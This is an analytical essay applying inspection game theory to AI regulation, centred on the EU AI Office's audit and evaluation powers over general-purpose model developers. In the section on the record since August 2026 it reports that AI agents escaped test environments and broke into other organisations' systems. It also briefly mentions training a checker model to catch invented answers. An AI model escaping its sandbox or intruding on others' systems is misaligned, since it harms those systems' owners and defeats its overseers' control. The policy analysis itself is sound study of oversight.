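# Do unused audit rights deter? Inspection powers and AI developers' safety and compute declarations

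## What an unused audit right is and when it deters

An audit right is a legal, contractual or treaty power to examine another party's records, models, staff or premises. Tax authorities hold such rights over taxpayers, arms-control bodies hold them over states, and governments are now acquiring them over companies that develop AI. Many holders audit only a small fraction of the parties they could, and some never audit anyone. Game theorists have studied since the 1960s how much an inspection power can achieve when it is used rarely or never. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from its origins in arms control and disarmament to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

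In a typical AI governance case, a developer declares to an authority which safety tests it ran on a new model, what the tests found, and how many arithmetic operations went into training the model (its training compute, counted in FLOP). The authority, unlike the developer, does not know whether the declaration is true. It has the power to demand logs, question engineers, test the model or visit a data centre, but each of these ties up scarce specialists, so it seldom does any of them. The practical question is whether a power it seldom uses can still keep the developer honest.

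An authority can leave its audit right unused for several reasons. It may inspect a few declarations at random, so that most developers are not inspected in a given year, although any of them could have been. It may inspect only after a trigger, such as a whistleblower's report or a compute figure that does not fit the developer's electricity use. Or it may have no intention of inspecting, because it has no budget, has no staff who can read a training log, or does not want a dispute with a large company. These cases may look the same to outsiders for years, but a developer working out what it can get away with will care a great deal which one it faces.

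### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer can gain an amount G by violating, for instance by skipping an expensive safety test and declaring that it ran one. The authority inspects any given declaration with probability q. An inspection finds a violation that is there with probability d, and a developer that the authority catches loses L, which covers the fine and whatever else follows from exposure. The violation brings in G and costs, on average, q × d × L. A developer that weighs only these amounts will comply when

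q × d × L > G

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied this kind of calculation to the study of law enforcement. In the summary given by *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Becker's offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. Because q and L are multiplied, a high penalty can substitute for frequent inspection. Economists took from Becker the advice to set penalties as high as possible and save money on inspectors. On that view, good enforcement means hardly ever exercising an audit right.

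Suppose a developer gains $50 million from a violation and faces a penalty of $1.2 billion, which is 3% of a $40 billion turnover and the sort of ceiling that the European Union's AI Act puts on fines. To deter the violation, the chance of an inspection (q) times the chance that the inspection finds the violation (d) must exceed 4.2% ($50 million divided by $1.2 billion). If d is 0.5, the authority has to inspect more than 8.3% of declarations, or about one in twelve. If d is 0.1, it has to inspect more than 42%, so the right would no longer be seldom used. If d is 0.04, no inspection rate is high enough, because even if the authority inspected every declaration, the expected penalty would be $48 million, $2 million less than the gain.

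The relevant d is the chance of detecting the violation the developer would actually choose. A developer knows which logs an inspector would ask for and which test results never reached a shared folder, so it can choose a violation that is hard to detect. Inspectors may be very good at spotting a crude misstatement of training compute, but that won't help them much if the developer can get the same advantage by describing a weak safety test in generous terms.

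Repeated declarations can strengthen deterrence a little. If a developer has to repeat the false statement in five successive declarations to keep its gain, and each carries a 1% chance of exposure, the total chance is 4.9%, which is just enough to deter in this example. But this calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, and inspectors who lack the tools to detect a violation in one inspection will probably still lack them in the next.

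If the gain from a violation exceeds the penalty, even certain detection won't deter it. Suppose the violation is worth $2 billion, perhaps because it brings a model to market months before a rival's. Even if the authority catches every violation, it takes only $1.2 billion from the developer, which treats the fine as a cost of doing business. If the authority could also take away the gain, the developer would lose $3.2 billion when caught, and a catch rate above 62.5% would deter it. However, a lead over rivals is hard to take away. In *Both eyes open*, a model of the market for AI auditing, Bova and colleagues (2024) treat the sanction as a delay. A company that an auditor catches must slow its development to a fraction of the safe speed, but it still has some chance of winning the market.

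A firm's option to leave also limits how severely a regulator can punish it. In the model of regulation in Ahmadzadeh (2026), *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, a firm can always reject the regulator's terms by shutting down, relocating or staying out of the market, so no punishment can leave it worse off than doing so would.

Timing matters too. *Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with agreements that have a critical time, the longest that illegal activity can go undetected without defeating the agreement's objectives. If inspectors discover a skipped safety test a year after a model's release, the finding may still support a fine, but the public will have been using the model all that time.

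### When the inspector chooses too

So far q has been fixed. In reality, an authority decides whether to inspect, and inspecting uses its resources. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1989) called the mistake of ignoring such decisions the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The chance of rain does not depend on whether a person without an umbrella stays at home, but police consider how drivers are likely to behave when deciding whether to enforce a speed limit.

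The simplest inspection game has two players who choose at the same time. An inspection costs the authority c. The authority values catching a violation at B and the harm from a violation at H.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | Developer: 0; authority: −c | Developer: G − dL; authority: −H + dB − c |
| Authority does not inspect | Developer: 0; authority: 0 | Developer: G; authority: −H |

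If dL exceeds G and dB exceeds c, no pair of certain choices is stable. If the developer is sure to comply, inspecting wastes c, so the authority does not inspect. If the authority is sure not to inspect, the developer violates, which makes inspection worthwhile, which in turn makes compliance worthwhile, and the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), both sides randomize. The developer violates with probability c/(dB), which leaves the authority indifferent about inspecting. The authority inspects with probability G/(dL), which leaves the developer indifferent about violating. Companies do not usually randomize over compliance, but c/(dB) can be read as the share of developers that violate.

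If an inspection costs the authority $2 million, a catch is worth $40 million, and d is 0.5 (all invented numbers), then 10% of developers violate and the authority inspects 8.3% of declarations. Doubling the penalty, L, to $2.4 billion cuts the inspection rate to 4.2% but does not change the violation rate, which is c/(dB) and so does not depend on L. With the heavier penalty, the authority needs only half as many inspections to keep developers indifferent between complying and violating, so the whole benefit of the reform is the money saved on inspections.

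This is the paradox of penalties, and it contradicts Becker's advice. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis answered his critics with two more models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. He found again that penalties change how the police behave but not how much crime there is. He also acknowledged that rival models of the same encounter give different results.

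The disagreement depends largely on what one assumes about the inspector. According to the formula, the paradox should hold only if B stays fixed when L rises. If an authority earns prestige or budget from large fines, its B grows with L, and heavier penalties do reduce violations. The paradox also applies only when the penalty is large enough to make violation unprofitable under certain inspection. With d at 0.5 and a gain of $50 million, any penalty under $100 million leaves violation profitable even if inspection is certain, so every developer violates. Raising the penalty from $80 million to $120 million therefore cuts violations from 100% to 10%, but raising it from there to $1.2 billion cuts them no further.

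Better detection reduces violations. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the violation rate falls from 10% to 6.25%, and the necessary inspection rate falls from 8.3% to 5.2%. Cheaper inspections also reduce violations. On this model, a government with money to spend on enforcement would do better to buy its inspectors tools and access than to raise a fine that is already large. If d is only 0.04, inspecting a violator has an expected value of $1.6 million but costs $2 million, so the authority never uses its audit right and every developer violates.

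Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues model a version of the game in which checking always reveals the truth, but the inspector bears an extra cost f whenever it checks a party that has complied. The equilibrium violation rate is then (c + f)/(B + f). With the figures above, it is 15.6% if f is $5 million and 5% if f is zero. They apply the model to training language models, where one model answers a question, a second decides whether to check the answer, and both adapt in response to rewards. They find that the two models generally do not settle into the mixed equilibrium, and they propose adjusting the rewards continually as the second model checks less often. On programming tasks, this cut false or invented answers by up to 52%. Their analysis of the problem applies to regulators better than their remedy does, because a legislature cannot adjust a regulator's incentives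 between training rounds.

### Commitment

Suppose the authority announces, before the developer decides whether to comply, that it will inspect a random 8.4% of declarations, and the developer believes it. The developer now faces fixed odds of inspection. At those odds it does not expect to gain from a violation, so it complies every time. Violations fall from 10% to zero, although the authority inspects about as often as it did in the game without an announcement.

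Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, introduced this idea and argued that the inspector should be the one to announce, because the other player has already promised to do its duty and can hardly threaten openly to break that promise. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the result for a general two-by-two game. The inspector commits to the same inspection probability as in the simultaneous game, the inspected party complies with certainty, and the inspector is better off while the inspected party is no worse off. In the running example, if a violation does $40 million of harm, the authority's expected loss per declaration drops from $4 million to about $170,000, the cost of the occasional inspection.

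The proof requires that the inspector prefer compliance to violation at that inspection rate. An inspector that cares about harm meets this condition, but one that cares only about how many violations it catches does not, so it has no reason to make a promise that would leave it with none to catch.

But the promise is expensive to keep once it works. When every developer complies, each inspection costs $2 million and finds nothing, so an official with a budget to defend will want to skip the next one. A developer that foresees this will not believe the announcement, and both sides return to the game with 10% violations. Ahmadzadeh lists reasons why a regulator's promise may not be credible: courts struggle to verify that a regulator has broken a promise to act at random, political pressure builds against measures that look pointless after the fact, and a reputation for keeping promises takes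 repeated dealings to build.

Maschler's solution, as von Stengel describes it, uses a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds outsiders can verify. A statutory minimum number of inspections would serve a similar purpose. Ahmadzadeh finds a less obvious solution for a regulator that cannot commit to inspecting. It may still be able to commit to terms that apply if it does not inspect and are so strict that the firm would walk away, leaving the regulator with nothing. The regulator then inspects to avoid that outcome. A similar rule for AI might keep a flagged model off the market until the authority has examined it, so that failing to inspect would cause a visible and costly delay.

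Fixed quotas of inspections weaken commitment. In the original inspection game, from Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (RAND Corporation, 1962), the inspector has a set number of inspections to spread over a longer series of items or events. Von Stengel extends the game to an inspected party that can count the visits and may violate more than once. With one inspection for three periods and a penalty equal in size to the reward, the inspector's best schedule is to inspect in the first period with probability one quarter, the second with one quarter and the third with one half. The inspected party complies until the inspection has happened and violates afterwards, so half the time a violator who waits gets a safe opportunity. Under such a quota, the deterrent is the inspection the authority has not yet used. Von Stengel mentions an alternative, a promised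 overall frequency with public randomisation, which seems to suit AI declarations better.

An authority that oversees several developers also has to decide how to divide its inspection effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes this choice for two inspected parties and inspections that can miss violations, with the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. If extra resources raise the chance of detection slowly at first and then faster, the inspectorate should put everything into one party chosen at random. If the first resources raise that chance the most, it should spread them evenly. Examining a frontier model looks more like the first case, since inspectors need access, computing power and trained staff before they can find anything.

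These are reasons to publish the inspection rate but keep the date and target of each inspection secret. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a committed audit that everyone can observe deters violations once its probability times its penalty reaches the gain from violating. If the auditor hides the probability, people respond to their own estimate of it. The paper assumes that this estimate is no higher than the true probability, so secrecy can only weaken deterrence. If people overestimate the probability, secrecy would strengthen deterrence instead. Whether they do has to be tested in experiments on real taxpayers and firms.

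*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result about a narrower duty, removing a person's data from a trained model on request. It compares undisclosed auditing, where auditor and operator choose simultaneously, with disclosed auditing, where the operator first sees how intensively the auditor will inspect. The paper proves that disclosure gives the auditor better value for its spending. In simulations built on real data, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the operator's by up to 75% over an existing benchmark. These percentages are a poor guide to how much a real regulator would save, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size. *Audit Games* (2013) also has the auditor commit first and the other side respond, in a setting where a hospital audits its employees' access to health records.

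### Auditors who live on catches

Governments may leave inspections to private auditors, in which case the commitment problem lies in how the auditors are paid. Bova and colleagues' model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can invest in high-quality methods, which it does at a loss unless the government pays it, or do cheap work that detects nothing. Each company learns which kind of auditor it has before deciding how safely to develop AI.

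Where the rewards of racing ahead are large enough and the risks low enough, companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. In other settings, they are safe anyway, and good auditing only adds cost. Auditing matters in the cases between these, where companies are safe only if the auditor is good.

If the government pays auditors for each unsafe company they catch, the cycle from the inspection game recurs, with the bounty in place of B. In the region where good auditing works, companies behave when they see a good auditor. The auditor then catches nobody, earns nothing for its investment and switches to the cheap method. The 2023 preprint of *Both eyes open* adds that companies that had been safe return to unsafe development once the auditor has given up good auditing, and that the auditors who remain in place provide only a "false impression of safety".

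Bova and colleagues recommend "Vigilant Incentives", under which governments pay auditors by default and withhold the money only on evidence that an auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. The proposal deals with the right problem, but somebody has to discover the missed violations, and the authors accept that governments would need strong monitoring capacity of their own. They also report that the benefits weaken when the market shrinks from 50 companies to about 10, which is closer to the number developing frontier AI.

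### Inspections that wait for a signal

Most random inspections fall on honest developers. An authority can instead hold the right in reserve until something looks wrong. Suppose a share s of violations raises a trigger, the authority follows up a share r of triggers, and an inspection finds the violation with probability d. The chance that the authority catches a given violator is then s × r × d. With s = 0.3, r = 0.5 and d = 0.5, this is 7.5%, which is above the 4.2% needed to deter the developer in the example, so the developer complies. If the authority follows up only one trigger in five, the chance falls to 3% and the developer violates. The break-even follow-up rate is about 28%.

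If triggers are never false, a developer that believes the 7.5% figure complies, so no trigger occurs and the authority never inspects. The right then deters completely without being used. The authority also doesn't need much commitment in this case. A trigger proves a violation, and inspecting it has an expected value of $20 million against a cost of $2 million, so the authority would want to inspect even if it had not promised to.

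In practice, some triggers are false alarms. A disgruntled employee may exaggerate, or a data centre may draw extra power for reasons unrelated to training. Dresher's memorandum covered such a case under a nuclear test ban, where earthquakes produce seismic events to inspect even when a state observes the treaty. False alarms bring the commitment problem back. Suppose 5% of honest declarations raise one. If 5% of developers are violating, about a quarter of all triggers are real, and following one up is worth $4.8 million on average. If only 1% are violating, fewer than 6% of triggers are real, the value drops to $1.1 million, and an inspection no longer covers its cost. So the better developers behave, the less reason the authority has to follow up a trigger, and developers can anticipate this.

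False alarms also use up capacity. An authority might receive 200 honest declarations a year and be able to manage two inspections. If 2% of the declarations raise a false alarm, the authority has four triggers and can follow up half of them, which is enough to deter. If 5% do, it has ten triggers and can follow up only a fifth, which is too few to deter even though the penalty and the inspectors' skill are unchanged.

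Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find a related effect in a game where a firm can respond to a sanction by redesigning its conduct into a new violation that the regulator must then detect. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring gives the regulator more work without reducing total harm. When human reviewers are scarce, the false-positive rate of the automated flags matters as much as the intensity of monitoring. False positives also harm innocent parties. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, false positives and audit costs reduce the benefit of auditing and can lead to a trap of excessive penalties. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, preserve the commitment approach when false alarms are possible by having the inspector notify the other side of its procedures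 in advance.

A declaration can itself trigger an inspection. The economics of costly verification, which began with a 1979 model by Robert Townsend, studies this kind of trigger. An investor cannot see how much a project earned and relies on the entrepreneur's report, which the investor can pay to verify. According to Ahmadzadeh's summary of the result, the best contract resembles a debt, in which the investor verifies only reports of low income because those are the reports a cheat would want to make. Applied to AI, the rule would direct inspectors to declarations that put training compute just under a regulatory threshold. Unlike whistleblowing, this trigger does not depend on information leaking from the company.

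Random and triggered inspections also work well together. The authority that follows up one trigger in five has only a 3% chance of catching a violator. If it also inspects a random 3% of declarations, that chance rises to about 4.4%, which is enough to deter. Random inspection covers violations that raise no signal and gives the authority a reason to keep a working inspection team.

### What a record of no inspections can show

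If an authority has held an audit right for two years and never used it, that record alone doesn't show whether the right deterred violations. When the triggers for inspection are reliable, perfect deterrence leads to no inspections, but there are also none if the authority ignores every complaint.

An unused audit right also fits other explanations. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a state that does not know which type of partner it has: a Violator that will cheat regardless, a Complier that would behave without verification, or a Deterrable that behaves because of it. The audit right is unnecessary with a Complier and deters cheating by a Deterrable, while a Violator may have cheated unnoticed. Weissenberger also derives conditions under which the best policy is not to verify at all, so a deliberate decision never to inspect is not necessarily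 negligent.

Chance also makes the inspection record harder to interpret when there are few declarations. If developers file ten declarations a year and the authority keeps to a policy of randomly inspecting 8.3% of them, 42% of years will pass without an inspection, as will more than one in six two-year periods. One year without an inspection is therefore weak evidence that the authority is neglecting its policy, but ten such years in a row would be strong evidence.

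Non-use alone, then, is not enough to tell successful deterrence from neglect. The most direct additional evidence is a log of triggers and what the authority did about each. An authority that received no credible signals and one that received thirty and pursued none have both carried out no inspections, but only the second has been negligent. Budgets, staff and legal preparations help to show whether the authority could have carried out an inspection at all. Exercises in which a cooperating developer plants a false entry in its records and inspectors try to find it can measure d, which is otherwise a guess.

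Random inspections provide evidence as well as deterrence, but a clean record means little until someone has established how reliably inspectors detect violations. If they detect half of the violations present where they inspect (d = 0.5), thirty clean inspections are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation rate of up to 19%. If they detect a tenth (d = 0.1), the upper limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

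Developers' behaviour around the date an audit right takes effect can also show whether it deters. If developers revise their earlier compute figures upwards or run tests they used to skip, and developers outside the authority's reach do not, the right is probably responsible. Researchers have made similar comparisons among taxpayers, village projects and polluting plants by changing the threat of an audit for some but not others. There are too few frontier AI developers to do this well. The remaining option is to wait for the facts to emerge in some other way, such as through a lawsuit, a leak or an accident investigation, and compare them with the declarations that nobody inspected at the time.

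## The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the right to audit companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent companies several sets of questions, but there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model under its new powers, ordered a company to change anything or fined anyone.

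### What developers must declare

How much a developer must declare depends mainly on training compute. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could cause large-scale harm.

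According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including details of how it developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also give information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most of the documentation therefore stays in the developer's files until someone asks for it.

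Article 52 of the Act requires a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP to notify the AI Office without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks can start before training ends, because the duty applies as soon as the provider knows the model will pass the threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

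Providers usually estimate training compute, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let them choose the method. The figure should be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A common method multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its provider has to notify the Commission. If the provider claims to have used 8 trillion tokens, the figure falls to 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP and the Article 55 duties seem not to apply.

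An inspector with a copy of the model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens has to come from the developer's own records. If the inspector works out the true total compute another way, such as from electricity use, the developer can reply that the true figure was only 25% above its estimate, which is within the allowed margin. The largest developers are so far above the threshold that understating their compute by this much would not help them, but it might tempt a company just over the threshold. Physical checks on the chips would help, but the Commission's powers over models do not include them.

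### From written questions to a market ban

The mildest power is the information request. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, so it does not have to suspect a violation first. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

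Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself when a developer's answers to its questions are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Under the first ground, a developer may avoid an evaluation by giving complete but false answers, even though honest but vague answers invite one.

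*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights (the file of its parameters), its source code, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a deadline and minimum speeds, so the developer cannot stall the testing with a slow connection. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters because a developer that could watch the tests would learn what the evaluators look for and what they miss.

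The Commission's own staff or independent experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission may choose experts from a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, or has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. That could exclude some of the best candidates, since developers also hire outside evaluators. A provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

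With this much access, evaluators should be good at finding out what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, but they will find it harder to check a developer's account of the past. Testing a model in December does not show whether the developer ran a safety test in March, as it claims. Evaluators need records and interviews to check that. Mondaq, a legal news service, describes inspections of premises and interviews only for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. For the models themselves, the Commission has to rely on documents, written answers and access to the model. The detection probability, d, is therefore likely to be much higher for a dangerous capability than for a skipped test.

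Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of an infringement, before it has opened proceedings for a fine.

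Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for intentional or negligent breaches of the rules, for false, incomplete or misleading answers, and for refusing access. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to ten years in total. A false declaration made in 2026 could therefore still lead to a fine in 2036 if the Commission has taken such a step in the meantime.

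The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for the violation that access might expose. A developer with something serious to hide may therefore prefer to refuse and pay the fine, especially if exposure would also bring lawsuits or lose it customers. The threat of losing the EU market, rather than the fine, makes refusal unattractive. The strength of Article 92 therefore depends on how likely developers think the Commission is to use Article 93.

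### The record since August 2026

Accounts of the first information requests differ on when the AI Office sent them and what legal form they took. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives Monday 24 August, which is consistent with Euractiv's report. Mätzler adds that the document was titled "Simple request for information".

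Mondaq, by contrast, calls the requests legally binding. Euractiv's account suggests that both descriptions could be right. Companies are legally required to answer, but if a company doesn't, the Commission sends a further request and can fine it for ignoring that one. EU competition law has a similar two-step procedure, in which a company risks a fine for a misleading answer to a simple request but not for silence. The August letters were probably the first step of this kind. If so, a company that answered falsely took a greater legal risk than one that did not answer.

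The requests covered security and copyright. On security, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. On copyright, it wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions.

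The Commission probably sent information requests on security and copyright to more than 30 companies in total. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, attributes that total to a Commission spokesman and places the companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv and Mondaq apply the figure to the copyright requests alone, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later spoke of about ten companies for security and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

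At first the Commission did not name the recipients. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the requests had gone mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, which left it unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any. Virkkunen later confirmed that both had, along with companies from China.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by 9 November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Diário de Notícias). On 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

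OpenAI and Anthropic had already filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits any power to request information, because a developer cannot hand over facts it never recorded. An authority would need to examine the systems directly to find them.

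Some of the press had by then reported an investigation. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited it as reporting that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest that this was an investigation only in a loose sense. She said that the first steps are always information requests and that the Commission could also open investigations.

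According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. This seems to have come out of talks with the companies, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could compel access. An Article 92 evaluation could in principle be under way without the public knowing, though the provider would know because the Commission has to request access by a formal decision.

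The AI Office is also still deciding how to run the most intrusive kind of evaluation. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks which internal models and logs the evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings. Evaluators with access to staff and records could check whether a developer ran the tests it declared, which they could not do by testing the model alone.

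### Would the Commission use its stronger powers?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them, mostly people with technical backgrounds, work in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament before the powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit therefore has about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the security questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

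The AI Office can draw on outside help from the Scientific Panel, whose members' expertise includes measuring compute, and from a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. In September the Commission said that it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). So it could probably carry out an evaluation, but it would struggle to carry out many.

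Suppose the Commission carried out one evaluation a year and chose at random among ten developers. Each would face a 10% chance of evaluation that year. The developer in the earlier example complies only if its chance of being caught exceeds 4.2%, so an evaluation would need a better than 42% chance of finding the violation. Evaluators might achieve that if a model's safeguards were weaker than its developer claimed, but probably not if the developer had skipped a test.

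The Commission has not announced a programme of random evaluations. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page, describes informal compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. A developer whose answers look satisfactory can therefore expect almost no chance of an evaluation unless something triggers one. The second ground in Article 92, the investigation of systemic risks, may leave room for random selection, because it does not strictly require an alert.

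#### Access before and after August

Without compulsory powers in spring 2026, the Commission had to negotiate with AI developers for access to their models. On 11 May it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then it had also held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without reaching an agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed governments. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access. He also could not say which EU body would receive OpenAI's model or how it would keep the model secure. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

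Regnier then made the coming powers part of the negotiation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported him saying that once the powers started in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA before August.

This is the best evidence so far that the audit right had an effect before anyone exercised it, but it is weak. Anthropic also had customers and governments to reassure, and OpenAI had volunteered months before anyone could compel it. A developer that volunteers can also choose which agency receives the model and on what terms, whereas under Article 92 the Commission decides both.

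#### What could trigger an evaluation

The AI Office opened three reporting channels when its powers took effect, some more useful than others against a model developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the general complaint tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers. A second channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but they must give their names, their reasons and, where they can, evidence. Such a company can notice missing documentation or a model that behaves badly, but it cannot see the developer's training runs or internal tests, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

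The whistleblower tool matters most for false declarations. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously through a secure inbox, and the AI Office can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. An insider may know that nobody ran a test or that a compute figure is wrong, and can tell the AI Office which records to request. If the AI Office acted on these reports, inspections would be more likely to happen and more likely to find a problem.

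The Scientific Panel can also alert the AI Office. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does respond to triggers. But this trigger was a series of break-ins that the press had covered for months. It is harder to predict how the AI Office would respond to a private tip about a false test report.

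#### A dispute over the law's reach

A developer might also challenge an evaluation in court. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude models in internal testing. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

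Even if the courts accept this, a developer can use a powerful model internally for months, and on the official's account the Commission would have no say over its testing unless something went wrong outside the company. The developer would still have to notify the Commission once it knew that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Office would know that the model exists but might have to wait for its release to examine it.

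#### Holding back the strongest power

There is a good case for keeping market bans in reserve. Scholars of regulation describe an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only when a company resists. Most companies comply at the persuasion stage because they expect each refusal to bring a harsher response. This frees the regulator's staff for difficult cases and keeps companies willing to share information, including the incident reports the AI Office depends on. A recall would also hurt European businesses that use the model, so it makes sense to try questions and binding commitments first. The replies to the August requests fit this account, since every company answered without the Commission threatening it individually.

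But answering a letter takes little effort. The enforcement pyramid works only if companies believe the Commission would use the sanctions at its top, and nobody has yet seen it restrict a frontier model. Doing so would take a widely used product away from European companies and possibly provoke a dispute with the US government. Virkkunen has said that Europe must speed up its own models so as not to depend on American and Chinese ones, which implies that it already does. A developer could reasonably conclude that the Commission would ban its model only after a disaster.

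The Commission's record under other laws gives some reason to take its fines more seriously than its bans. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, which shows it was willing to penalise a large American company. Google changed how it displays search results in September. But anyone can see search results, whereas to fine a developer for a false safety declaration, the Commission would first have to find out what happened inside the company.

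The Commission could make its threat more credible, without banning anything, by evaluating one model under Article 92, even one it has no reason to suspect, and publishing how long access took and what the evaluators could check. If the developer cooperated, the AI Office would gain experience and other developers would learn that evaluations happen. If the developer refused or went to court, the Commission would find out how well its audit right works before needing it in an emergency.

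## Scheduled audits and voluntary access in the United States

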